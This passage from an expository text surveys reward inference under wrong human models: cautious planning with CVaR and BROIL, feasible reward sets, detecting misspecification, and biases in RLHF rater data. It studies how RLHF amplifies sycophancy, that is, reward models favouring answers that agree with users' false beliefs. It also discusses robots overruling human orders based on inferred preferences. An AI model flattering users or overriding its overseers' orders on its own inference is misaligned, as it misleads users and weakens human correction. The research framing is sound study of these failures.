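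exp(β × the reward, under w, of the behaviour that the written function produces on the test map)

The test map has no lava, so the value of lava under w can't affect this probability. A designer who leaves lava at 0 has therefore given no evidence that lava is harmless, and the robot's belief about lava stays as spread out as its prior.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to rewards of −1, 0 and 1 for each square of lava. It can cross two squares of lava or take a detour with a reward of −0.6. The expected reward for crossing is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of reward functions from the robot's belief and choose the plan with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Crossing could give a reward of −2, while the detour always gives −0.6, so the robot takes the detour. In their simulations,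 this kind of planning mostly kept the robot off the lava.

The robot would also take the detour to avoid a harmless red carpet it had never seen before. Brown and colleagues object that this is too cautious for many jobs. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner would do much less harm by misjudging an unfamiliar floor pattern.

### Mixing expected reward with the worst cases

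Brown and colleagues let the designer choose how cautious to be. Their method, BROIL (Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning), gives each plan a score:

score = λ × expected reward + (1 − λ) × CVaR

The weight λ runs from 0, where only the worst cases count, to 1, where only the average does. In the earlier choice between a bold and a careful action, the robot gave reward function A 80% and B 20%. The bold action had an expected value of 4 and a CVaR of −20 at the worst 20%, and the careful one had 2.8 and 2. The robot therefore picks the bold action only if:

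4λ − 20(1 − λ) > 2.8λ + 2(1 − λ)

This requires λ to be above about 0.95. Even a designer who puts 90% of the weight on expected value gets the careful action.

With only two actions, the robot can compare the scores directly. For longer tasks, Brown and colleagues turn the problem into a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. They describe a plan by u(s, a), the expected number of times that it takes action a in situation s, with later times discounted. The plan's reward under a candidate Rᵢ is then the sum of u(s, a) × Rᵢ(s, a). The values of u can't be negative, and they have to balance, so that visits to each situation equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals:

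Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ × Σ P(s | s′, a′) × u(s′, a′), summed over all s′ and a′

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ leads from s′ to s. CVaR needs one more step, because its formula contains a maximum. For each candidate, the programme adds a variable zᵢ for how far the plan's reward falls short of a threshold σ. It requires zᵢ to be at least zero and at least σ minus the reward under Rᵢ. It then maximises:

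λ × Σ pᵢ × (reward under Rᵢ) + (1 − λ) × [σ − (Σ pᵢ × zᵢ) / q]

where pᵢ is the probability of Rᵢ and q is the worst fraction. The paper's appendix prints a plus sign before the shortfall term in one version, which would reward plans for falling short, but the main text has the correct sign. On a laptop, the programme took about two minutes for a grid of 3,600 squares, once the robot had its belief.

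The best plan may be random. In the factory example, the most cautious plan repairs machines in the middle stages of ageing only some of the time. Across a factory full of machines, this evens out the losses. But a person with one cup of hot coffee gets only one outcome, so the score overstates how much a coin flip between two risky plans protects them.

### Cautious compared with what?

Brown and colleagues also tested BROIL on a grid of white and red squares, where the robot did not know the penalty for either colour. The robot saw one demonstration, which stayed on white squares and ended at the exit. It then had to plan a route from a corner that the demonstration never reached. The shortest way out from there crossed a red square.

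With λ at 0, the most cautious setting, the robot took the shortcut across red squares. White squares probably carried a penalty too, so the longer route across them was also risky. Brown and colleagues then scored each plan by how much better it did than the demonstrator under the same reward function. Because the demonstrator had avoided red, the shortcut now scored badly under any candidate reward function that penalized red heavily, and the most cautious robot avoided red entirely.

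Measuring rewards relative to the demonstrator's also keeps the choice of zero point from affecting the decision. Adding 25 to every reward under B made CVaR switch to the bold action. If the demonstrator took the careful action, the bold one does better by 7 under A and worse by 22 under B, whatever constant we add to every reward under B. CVaR at the worst 20% then picks the careful action with or without the added 25.

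Brown and colleagues judged the plans by the robot's own belief about the reward, without choosing a true reward function. By that measure, both versions of BROIL did better than a method that ignores risk and one that plans for the worst case. The comparison shows that BROIL makes good use of a belief, but it can't show what happens when the belief is wrong.

### Larger tasks

The linear programme requires a list of situations and a model of what each action does. Javed and colleagues removed both requirements by improving a plan through trial and error. At each step, the robot tries its current plan, calculates the average reward under each candidate, and finds which candidates make up the worst fraction. It then adjusts the plan to earn more, giving extra weight to those candidates. With the 80/20 belief, λ at 0.5 and q at 20%, a robot following the bold plan would give B a weight of 0.2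 × (0.5 + 0.5 / 0.2), or 60%, and A the remaining 40%.

In one task, the robot used three comparisons between human demonstrations to learn to pick up rubbish. In another, a simulated arm reached for a target and sometimes had to pass a region that no demonstration had entered. The table compares the cautious robot with one that had the same kind of belief but maximised expected reward.

| Task and measure | Cautious robot | Expected reward only |
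|---|---|---|
| Rubbish: pieces collected | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Rubbish: steps in the forbidden area | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Arm: steps in the unknown region | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| Arm: steps at the target | 102 | 94.5 |

The arm's situation is similar to that of the robot facing unseen lava. Its candidate reward functions gave the unknown region values from −1 to 1, but the average happened to be positive, so the robot that maximised expected reward often entered the region. The difference at the target is small compared with the variation between test runs.

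In the rubbish task, caution made the robot more productive. The better demonstrations included more time on the white part of the floor, so on average the candidate reward functions gave about as much reward for being there as for picking up rubbish. A robot could therefore score well on average by staying on the white floor and doing little. But some candidates gave the white floor a negative reward, so the cautious robot went after the rubbish, which it expected to earn reward under more of them.

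Javed and colleagues also tested a boxing video game, where the cautious robot scored 23.9 and the next best method scored 1.7. For the rubbish and boxing tasks, they reported results for the value of λ that worked best. This makes the method look better than it would in practice, because a designer wouldn't know that value in advance. Extreme caution also made learning unstable. In a navigation task, the robot with λ at 0, the most cautious setting, had a lower average and a worse CVaR than the one with λ at 0.2.

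### Caution can't restore a reward that the robot has ruled out

Suppose a wrong human model has made the robot certain of reward function A. The robot then considers only A, under which the bold action earns 10 and the careful one earns 3. It picks the bold action whether it uses expected value, maximin, minimax regret, CVaR or any mixture of expected value and CVaR, and it loses 20 if reward function B is true.

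This can happen even when the probability of B is above zero. Suppose B has probability b, which is smaller than the worst fraction q. Then the CVaR is 10 − 30b/q for the bold action and 3 − b/q for the careful one, so the robot picks the bold action once b falls below about 0.24q.

The robot starts undecided about whether the person likes spilling or wants the cup upright. It wrongly assumes that the person could have followed all five trajectories, so each 75% spill multiplies the odds that the person likes spilling by about 12.

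| 75% spills seen | Probability of B | Expected value picks | CVaR at worst 20% picks | CVaR at worst 1% picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Careful | Careful | Careful |
| 1 | 7.6% | Bold | Careful | Careful |
| 2 | 0.67% | Bold | Bold | Careful |
| 3 | 0.055% | Bold | Bold | Bold |

Going from the worst 20% to the worst 1% protects the person for only one more demonstration. Maximin would keep choosing the careful action as long as B remained a candidate, but a robot that works from samples can miss B by chance. After four demonstrations, the probability of B is about 0.0045%, so a sample of 2,000 reward functions, the number that Brown and colleagues drew, would include B only about 9% of the time.

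Cautious planning therefore needs inference that does not rule out the true reward function. A robot that assumed the 75% spill was the person's only option would still be undecided about the reward function, so it would take the careful action under every rule in the table.

### Planning over every reward that fits

A robot could also do without a belief and consider every reward function that fits the behaviour it saw, a collection called the feasible set. The robot still needs a rule for choosing a plan, because reward functions that fit the same behaviour can lead to different plans in a new setting. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three kinds of rule. Best-case methods pick any member of the set, with no guarantee that it is the true one. Worst-case methods minimise the largest regret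 over the set, and average-case methods minimise the average regret.

Minimizing worst-case regret can be useless when rewards have no limit. In an example close to Lazzati and Metelli's, a building has three doors that all lead back to the same room, and a person always takes the first. The robot must plan in another building, where the second door leads to a room the person never visited. One feasible reward function gives that room a value of k, and another gives k for using the first door. Whichever door the robot takes, some feasible reward function makes its regret proportional to k, which can be arbitrarily large. Every plan therefore has infinite worst-case regret, so the rule can't choose between them.

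Requiring each reward to lie between −1 and 1 fixes this, but the limits are arbitrary and may affect which plan the robot chooses. Finding the worst case is also computationally hard in general.

To average over reward functions, the robot must choose weights for them, and that choice is arbitrary. Lazzati and Metelli show that even giving equal weight to every reward function within the limits is not neutral. In a task with two situations and two actions in each, there are four simple plans. For someone who hardly discounts the future, one of these plans is best for only a sixth of the reward functions, rather than a quarter, because three of the rewards must fall in a particular order. A robot with equal weights therefore assumes, before it observes anyone, that people are less likely to follow that plan.

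Lazzati and Metelli choose weights that treat all plans equally in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. Minimising average regret is then the same as planning with the centre of the feasible set, which they call the reward centroid. For a person modelled as Boltzmann-rational, the centroid gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it relative to their most frequent action.

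The coffee drinker spills 75% of the cup 78% of the time and all of it 22% of the time. The centroid therefore gives the smaller spill a reward of 0 and the full spill ln(0.22 / 0.78), about −1.25, which ranks them correctly. But the person never carries the cup level. When the robot estimates the frequencies from data, the algorithm replaces any zero with a small positive number, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If that number is 1% and the robot treats carrying the cup level as one of the person's options, it gives that option −4.4 and ranks it below the full spill.

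In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the robot similarly tried to repeat the person's actions as far as the new environment allowed. Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the centroid is optimal in the person's own environment if the human model is right. Repeating a person's actions is a sensible default if they demonstrated what they want, but it can't help someone who was unable to demonstrate it.

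### Demonstrators who aren't optimal

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) build a feasible set of reward functions without assuming that anyone performs the task well. The designer specifies a limit on how far each person falls short of the best plan. The robot keeps a reward function only if everyone's shortfall under it stays within their limit, so each new person can only shrink the set.

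The guarantees rest on the assumption that the declared limits don't rule out the true reward function, rather than on a model of how people make mistakes. Suppose the reward is −w times the fraction spilled, with w between −1 and 1, and the true w is 1. The coffee drinker spills 75%, so their reward is 0.75 lower than for a clean carry. If the designer declares a limit of 0.1, the robot keeps only values of w from −0.4 to 0.13, which excludes the true one. With a limit of 0.75, it keeps the true value but also every other value from −1 to 1.

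A second person helps if their limitations are different. Suppose someone with steadier hands always spills 25%, and the designer declares a limit of 0.25 for them. This rules out every w below −1/3. A robot that gives the remaining values equal weight and averages over them will spill nothing. A robot that minimizes its maximum regret will spill 25%, because its regret is then at most 0.25, while the regret from spilling nothing could be as high as 0.33. It spills some coffee in case the person mildly likes spilling.

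Kim and colleagues tested this way of combining demonstrations from different people on a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly best plan fell short under the inferred reward function. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A standard maximum-entropy method hardly improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the routes most people took as the good ones.

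When designers don't know the right limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance. Limits that are too tight can exclude the true reward function from the set without any obvious sign. An empty set would be a clear warning, but the set is never empty, because a reward function that values everything equally makes every plan optimal and so satisfies any limit. In the coffee example, that function is w = 0.

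### Noticing that the human model is wrong

A robot can sometimes tell that none of its candidate reward functions explains what a person is doing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu et al., 2020) proposes using the rationality coefficient, β, to detect this. The robot estimates β along with the reward function instead of assuming a value. If even the best candidate makes the person look careless, the estimate of β falls and the robot draws weaker conclusions from the person's behaviour. The robot can't tell whether the person is careless or cares about something it can't represent, but learning little is reasonable in both cases.

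Suppose a person pushes a robot arm around a vase, but the robot's two candidate reward functions depend only on distance from a laptop. One favours "near" and the other "far", and each values a push in its preferred direction 1 more than a push in the other. Of six pushes, four happen to bring the arm closer to the laptop. With β fixed at 5, the odds in favour of "near" rise to about 22,000 to 1. If the robot instead starts with equal probability on β = 0.5 and β = 5, it ends with 99.9% probability on the lower value and only 73% on "near".

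In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues used the same idea to keep robots from colliding with people. For example, a robot expects someone to walk straight to their destination, but the person steps around a spill that the robot doesn't know about. The robot's estimate of β drops, so its predictions spread over more possible movements. If one of two possible steps is worth 1 more to the person than the other, the robot gives it a probability of 99.3% when β is 5 but only 62% when β is 0.5. The robot keeps further away to allow for the extra possibilities. When the person's movements fit the model again, it can pass closer.

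### When to obey and when to ask

A robot that doubts its inference can also do what the person tells it. *Should Robots be Obedient?*, by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants. If people make mistakes, the second robot can do better. Suppose someone always wants the same thing but gives the right one of two orders only 78% of the time. A robot that follows the majority of the last three orders is right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for an obedient robot.

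This advantage depends on the robot's model. A robot whose candidate rewards leave out something the person cares about may overrule good orders and grow more confident as it does. Milli and colleagues suggest checking how often the robot would disobey its first few orders. A robot with the right model should mostly follow these, because it has little other evidence yet. If it doesn't, its model may be wrong, and it should go back to obeying. They recommend erring on the side of obedience, though this helps only if the person can give the order they mean. The coffee drinker can say "keep it level", but a robot that obeys only the joystick will still spill the coffee.

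A robot can ask a question before it acts, but its belief may mislead it about when to ask. In the bold-or-careful example, a reliable answer would let the robot earn 10 under A and 2 under B. If the robot would otherwise take the bold action, the answer raises its reward by 22 when B is true, so the expected value of asking is 22 times the probability of B. That is 4.4 when the probability is 20%, but only 0.012 after three misread spills. A robot that asks only when it expects the answer to be worth the effort will stop asking once a wrong model has made it confident.

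Merker and colleagues use a separate test to decide when to ask questions. The test identifies features that vary a lot between demonstrations. To set the threshold, they simulate demonstrations that aim for a feature and demonstrations that ignore it.

In a study with twelve people, the robot named the feature it was unsure about, acted out what it had learned, or gave no guidance. Naming the feature raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two approaches lowered it slightly. Much of this gain came from treating the new demonstrations as reliable about the named feature and unreliable about the rest. Without this adjustment, the quality fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When all three conditions used the adjustment, the differences between them weren't significant. The named feature was always the right one, so the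 study didn't test whether the robot could find it.

In the follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot keeps what it inferred about the features that the person demonstrated well and goes back to complete uncertainty about the neglected ones. Its questions then concentrate on the neglected features, because it chooses each pair of trajectories to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. In simulation, the reward after five questions was 13.0% higher than for a robot that kept its original belief. In a study with twelve people, both the revised belief and an explanation of what to look for improved the results after ten questions, though the researchers again told the robot which features were neglected.

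When the robot wrongly flags a well-demonstrated feature, it discards good information and does worse until answers to its questions replace that information. Missing a neglected feature seems more dangerous, because the robot stays confident in its mistake and has little reason to ask about that feature.

Explanations can also focus people too much on the neglected feature. When people thought only about that feature, their answers didn't show how to balance it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance improved over the first few questions and then declined.

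### Errors that leave no trace

These checks work only if the person's behaviour looks odd under every candidate reward function. If a wrong candidate predicts the behaviour as well as the truth would, the checks will not reveal the error. In the vase example, suppose the vase always stands on the far side of the arm, so that all six pushes go towards the laptop. The robot becomes 99.7% sure of "near" and 94% sure that β is 5, which makes the person look reliable.

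| What the robot gets wrong | What the behaviour looks like | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores a vase that the person avoids from different sides | Careless under every candidate | A low estimate of β |
| Ignores a vase that is always on the same side | A firm preference about the laptop | Moving the vase |
| Takes inattention to the laptop for indifference | The same as real indifference | Asking about the laptop |
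| Thinks that the person could have kept the cup level | A fairly reliable preference for spilling | Asking the person to compare a clean carry with a full spill |
| Assumes the wrong discount factor, as in the shop example | Exactly what the robot predicts | Watching visits to the shop that take more or less time |

Merker and colleagues' test can't detect the coffee drinker's problem, because the size of the spill hardly varies. Estimating β doesn't help either. If the robot assumes all five trajectories were possible, the best explanation is that the person likes spilling and has a β of about 3, which isn't suspiciously low.

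What the person never does gives slight evidence of this error. Someone who likes spilling and has a β of 3 should spill half the cup or less about 20% of the time. The chance that they never do so is about 10% in ten demonstrations and 0.1% in thirty. A robot that checks its predictions this way could eventually tell that its human model is wrong, but not whether the person is unable or unwilling to make a smaller spill. It would have to stop and ask, and it may already have emptied the cup by then.

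## Wrong assumptions about the raters who train language models

Developers who train language models on people's judgements face the same inference problem as a robot watching a person carry coffee, and they mostly use the same model of the human. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method, RLHF, in three stages. Developers first train a model to imitate answers that people wrote. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores each answer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

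The step from choices to scores uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the Boltzmann model with two options:

P(the rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

If β is 1 and raters choose A over B 75% of the time, the fitted scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. Developers know the choice set here, but they still assume that one reward function describes all the raters, that raters err only at random, and that a single score per answer can account for every choice.

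### Raters who want different things

Suppose β is 5 and one rater in five values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0. Everyone else values B at 0.2 and A at 0. A has the higher average value, 0.20 against 0.16, but raters choose B 59% of the time. The minority's choices show which answer they prefer, but not that they care five times as much as the majority.

People would also choose B 59% of the time if everyone valued it 0.07 more than A. If each person makes only one comparison, the two populations produce identical data, so no learner can tell which answer is better on average, however many people compare them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference-learning theory, cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that developers need rankings of at least three answers to identify the types of rater in their data.

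Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove how much this can cost. They measure distortion, which is the average value of the best possible policy divided by that of the learned one, in the worst population. Their proof assumes that values lie between 0 and 1, that each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own reward function, and that each person makes one comparison. Even with unlimited raters, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

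(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5, so a learner may get only 39% of the achievable value when β is 5. A higher β makes the worst case worse because people who choose very reliably give almost the same answers whether they care a little or a lot. When each person makes several comparisons, the bound still applies to RLHF, but not to every possible method.

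Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't use scores, achieves this bound. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. RLHF can do far worse when it has to stay close to the original model. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, or without limit if the developers choose the pairs in certain ways.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a short version of the proof for Nash learning. If a person values the learned policy's answer at u and a rival answer at v, then:

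P(prefers the learned answer) − P(prefers the rival) ≤ 2β × (u/4 − ℓ × v)

Here ℓ is [1 / (1 + exp(−β)) − 1/2] / β. The right-hand side is linear in u and v, so the inequality also holds for averages over people. No rival beats the Nash policy on average, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. The average u must therefore be at least 4ℓ times the average v. When β is 5, 4ℓ is 0.39.

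Only the inequality depends on the Bradley-Terry formula. Even if the formula is false, no rival beats the policy on average, but this no longer guarantees people any particular share of the achievable value.

Brodkey and colleagues also extend the method to give different answers to different groups, which may overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Because they simulated the comparisons, the test doesn't show how well the method works when people's choices don't follow the formula.

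### When no score fits

People's preferences can also be circular, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that no single score can then reproduce them. The paper's guarantees still hold when the Bradley-Terry formula is false, but they include extra terms for the resulting error.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a numerical example in which a user states a false belief and the model has four possible answers. Answers a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct them. Raters prefer c to b 64% of the time, b to d 98% of the time, and d to c 94% of the time. The table adds the share of comparisons that each answer wins if raters see pairs drawn from the model's own answers.

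| Answer | Effect | Share of the model's answers | Comparisons won | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Agrees | 10% | 42.5% | −0.274 |
| b | Agrees | 50% | 51.1% | 0.024 |
| c | Corrects | 30% | 55.2% | 0.145 |
| d | Corrects | 10% | 42.3% | −0.281 |

Raters prefer d to c 94% of the time, but the best-fitting model predicts 40% and ranks c above d. Answer d scores badly because half of the language model's answers are b, the one answer that nearly always beats it. If raters saw every pair equally often, d would win 61% of its comparisons and c only 43%, and the fitted scores would rank d above c. If the formula were correct, the mix of pairs would affect how precisely developers could estimate the scores, but not which scores they would reach with unlimited data.

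The fitted scores also hide the bias that Shapira and colleagues were looking for, which they measure as the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. That average is 0.32 here, yet agreeing answers score 0.07 less on average than correcting ones. The average log-odds are positive only because raters choose b over d 98% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer in only 48% of these comparisons, so a simple count and the average log-odds give opposite results even before anyone fits a score.

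Shapira and colleagues prove that the measured bias still predicts the direction of the reward if the formula fits well enough:

average reward gap ≥ average log-odds − (average error in the predicted probabilities) / (δ × (1 − δ))

All the true and predicted probabilities for these pairs must lie between δ and 1 − δ. In the example, the average error is 17 percentage points and δ is 0.02, so the last term is 8.8. This is much larger than the measured bias of 0.32, so the bound is useless. It becomes informative only when the errors are small and raters are rarely close to unanimous.

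### Biases that raters share

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models favour agreement, using prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the user's mistake. On the other prompts, it made agreement less likely. Some of the difference in scores may reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer.

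Replacing raters with a language model doesn't remove the problem. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that treating a biased judge's labels as human labels can pull the fitted reward away from what people want. How far it moves depends on which features of an answer the judge's errors correlate with and which comparisons the developers select.

Adding more sources of feedback can't guarantee a cure either. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) considers M sources over K rounds. It assumes that each source's choice probabilities differ from the ideal ones by at most ω in total, added up over the rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, every algorithm faces some case in which its total regret is at least:

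the smaller of K and [the larger of √(K/M) and ω]

With 10,000 rounds and four sources, the square root is 50. If the probabilities can be off by five percentage points in every round, ω is 500. Using 100 sources would reduce the square root to 10 and leave ω unchanged. This is a worst case over every pattern of error within the limit, including patterns that seem designed to mislead, so ordinary biases may do less harm.

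*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper, gives another lower bound, but its premises imply something different from its conclusion. On some hard questions, raters favour the better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in one of two possible worlds and 1/2 − ε in the other. The lower bound on the learner's loss shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. Gaikwad also argues that a learner could recover quickly if an oracle identified the hard questions.

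Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and ε is 0.1. In the first world, A is better, and raters choose A 60% of the time. In the second, B is better, but raters still choose A 60% of the time. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so no amount of data can tell the worlds apart. If the stakes are the same in both, the learner must lose at least half of what is at stake in one of them. The oracle doesn't help, because it identifies the hard questions but not whether raters are right about them. The printed lower bound is still true, but it is far too weak, and the promised recovery doesn't follow. To do better, the learner needs information about which way the raters are biased.

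### Correcting a bias that developers can name

Horter and colleagues get this information from a language model that judges each comparison. It estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the developers then set β for that comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, β is 0.95 for a choice with D = 0.2 and 0.05 for one with D = 0.8.

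The researchers used a set of about 30,000 questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, each with a correct answer and a biased one. In the main experiment, they labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. A model trained with β fixed at 1 gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. A model trained with the adjusted β was correct 67.6% of the time. Random values and fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as 1.

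Under the Bradley-Terry formula, with three biased labels for each correct one, the fitted score favours the correct answer only if β is more than three times as high for correct labels as for biased ones. A uniformly low β fails here because any fixed value makes that ratio 1. In the example with D at 20% and 80%, the ratio is 20, which is enough. With five biased labels for each correct one, the ratio has to exceed five, and the method's accuracy fell to 53.5%.

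This design guards against a wrong model of the rater if the judge can recognise the bias. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method improved on the fixed β by over 80 percentage points. For the four on which its accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to calibrate the judge and choose k and θ, which developers can't do when nobody knows what an unbiased rater would say. They proved no guarantee and simulated the biased labels instead of collecting them from people.

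Shapira and colleagues propose keeping the fitted reward and subtracting a penalty from it whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. Suppose the original model agrees 40% of the time, and training on the fitted reward would double the weight of agreeing answers relative to the others. Agreement would then rise to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. A penalty that halves the weight of agreeing answers would bring it back to 40%.

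Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the original model, the right penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have given. This holds even if the Bradley-Terry formula is false, because the penalty limits what the model does and requires no assumption about how the raters chose. But developers need a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and the penalty doesn't address other biases. Shapira and colleagues didn't test it, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

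### Penalising uncertain scores

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models in the same way on the same comparisons and found that they gave noticeably different scores to the same answer. Their method uses the average of the ten scores as the reward and the variance as a measure of uncertainty. Ordinary RLHF penalises the language model for changing the probability of an answer. The method multiplies this penalty by the variance, so the language model stays closer to its original behaviour where the scores are uncertain.

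A cautious policy of this kind is provably no more likely than an ordinary one to do worse than the original model. In a simulated example with three answers, the worst answer had the least certain score. Ordinary training had a 39% chance of producing a policy worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% for cautious training. When the scores are accurate, the ordinary policy may earn more, so caution can lower the average result.

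The paper also gives a formula for the best policy under a related constraint. The formula divides each score by its variance. As printed, it would give a different policy if every score rose by the same amount, even though comparisons can't determine the scores' zero point. The correct solution to the stated problem subtracts a common baseline from the scores before dividing, so the policy doesn't depend on the zero point.

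The proof assumes that each score equals the true reward plus independent noise that averages zero. This fits errors caused by too little data or unstable training, but not a bias that raters share. Suppose a correction is truly worth 1 and flattery 0, but all the raters judge flattery as if it were worth 2. With enough comparisons, all ten reward models will score flattery at about 2. Their scores will vary little, so the variance penalty will hardly discourage the language model from flattering people. The guarantee can hold without the Bradley-Terry formula, but only if the scores are right on average, and a false formula gives no reason to expect that.

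### Preparing for the strongest rival answers

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, make Nash learning risk-averse. Ordinary Nash learning scores an answer by its average chance of beating answers from another copy of the model. Horwitz and colleagues replace this average with a measure that gives more weight to the opposing answers it does worst against. One option is CVaR, which cautious robots also apply to candidate reward functions. Another is entropic risk, which uses exponential weights and has no cut-off.

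Their theorems take as given the probability that raters prefer one answer to another, for every pair of answers, so they allow circular preferences and don't need the Bradley-Terry formula. If the penalty for leaving the original model is strong enough, training the model against itself converges to a single solution. With n comparisons, the bound on the distance between the learned policy and this solution shrinks as 1/n. Under CVaR, which averages over only the worst fraction of outcomes, the bound also grows with the inverse square of that fraction. At the worst 12.5%, it is 64 times as large as for the average over all outcomes, other things being equal, so a more cautious learner may need more data.

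In the experiments, a model won on a prompt only if a language model judge preferred its answer and the answer was safer than the opponent's. In one set of runs, the cautious models did about as well as the standard one on preference alone, and 1 to 3 percentage points better on safety. In another, Horwitz and colleagues looked at the worst 12.5% of 100 random prompts. The best cautious model won 37.1% of the time on those prompts, compared with 27.1% for its standard counterpart.

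That is a large difference, but it rests on about a dozen prompts, and the reported spreads were 9.5 and 12.3 points. The choice of risk measure also mattered. A model trained with CVaR at 12.5% won 30.8% of the time on these prompts, compared with 36.8% for one trained at 25%. One reason may be that training prepared the models for difficult rival answers, while the test used difficult prompts.

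The method can reduce the harm from averaging away strong objections, but it treats the raters' preferences as the standard, including any bias they share. In Shapira and colleagues' example, if the opponent is the original model and a tie counts as half a win, answer c, which corrects the user, has the highest average chance of winning, at 54%, compared with 51% for b. But c wins only 6% of the time against d, which makes up a tenth of the opponent's answers. In b's worst 10% of cases, it faces c and wins 36% of the time. CVaR at the worst 10% therefore picks b, which agrees with the user's false belief.
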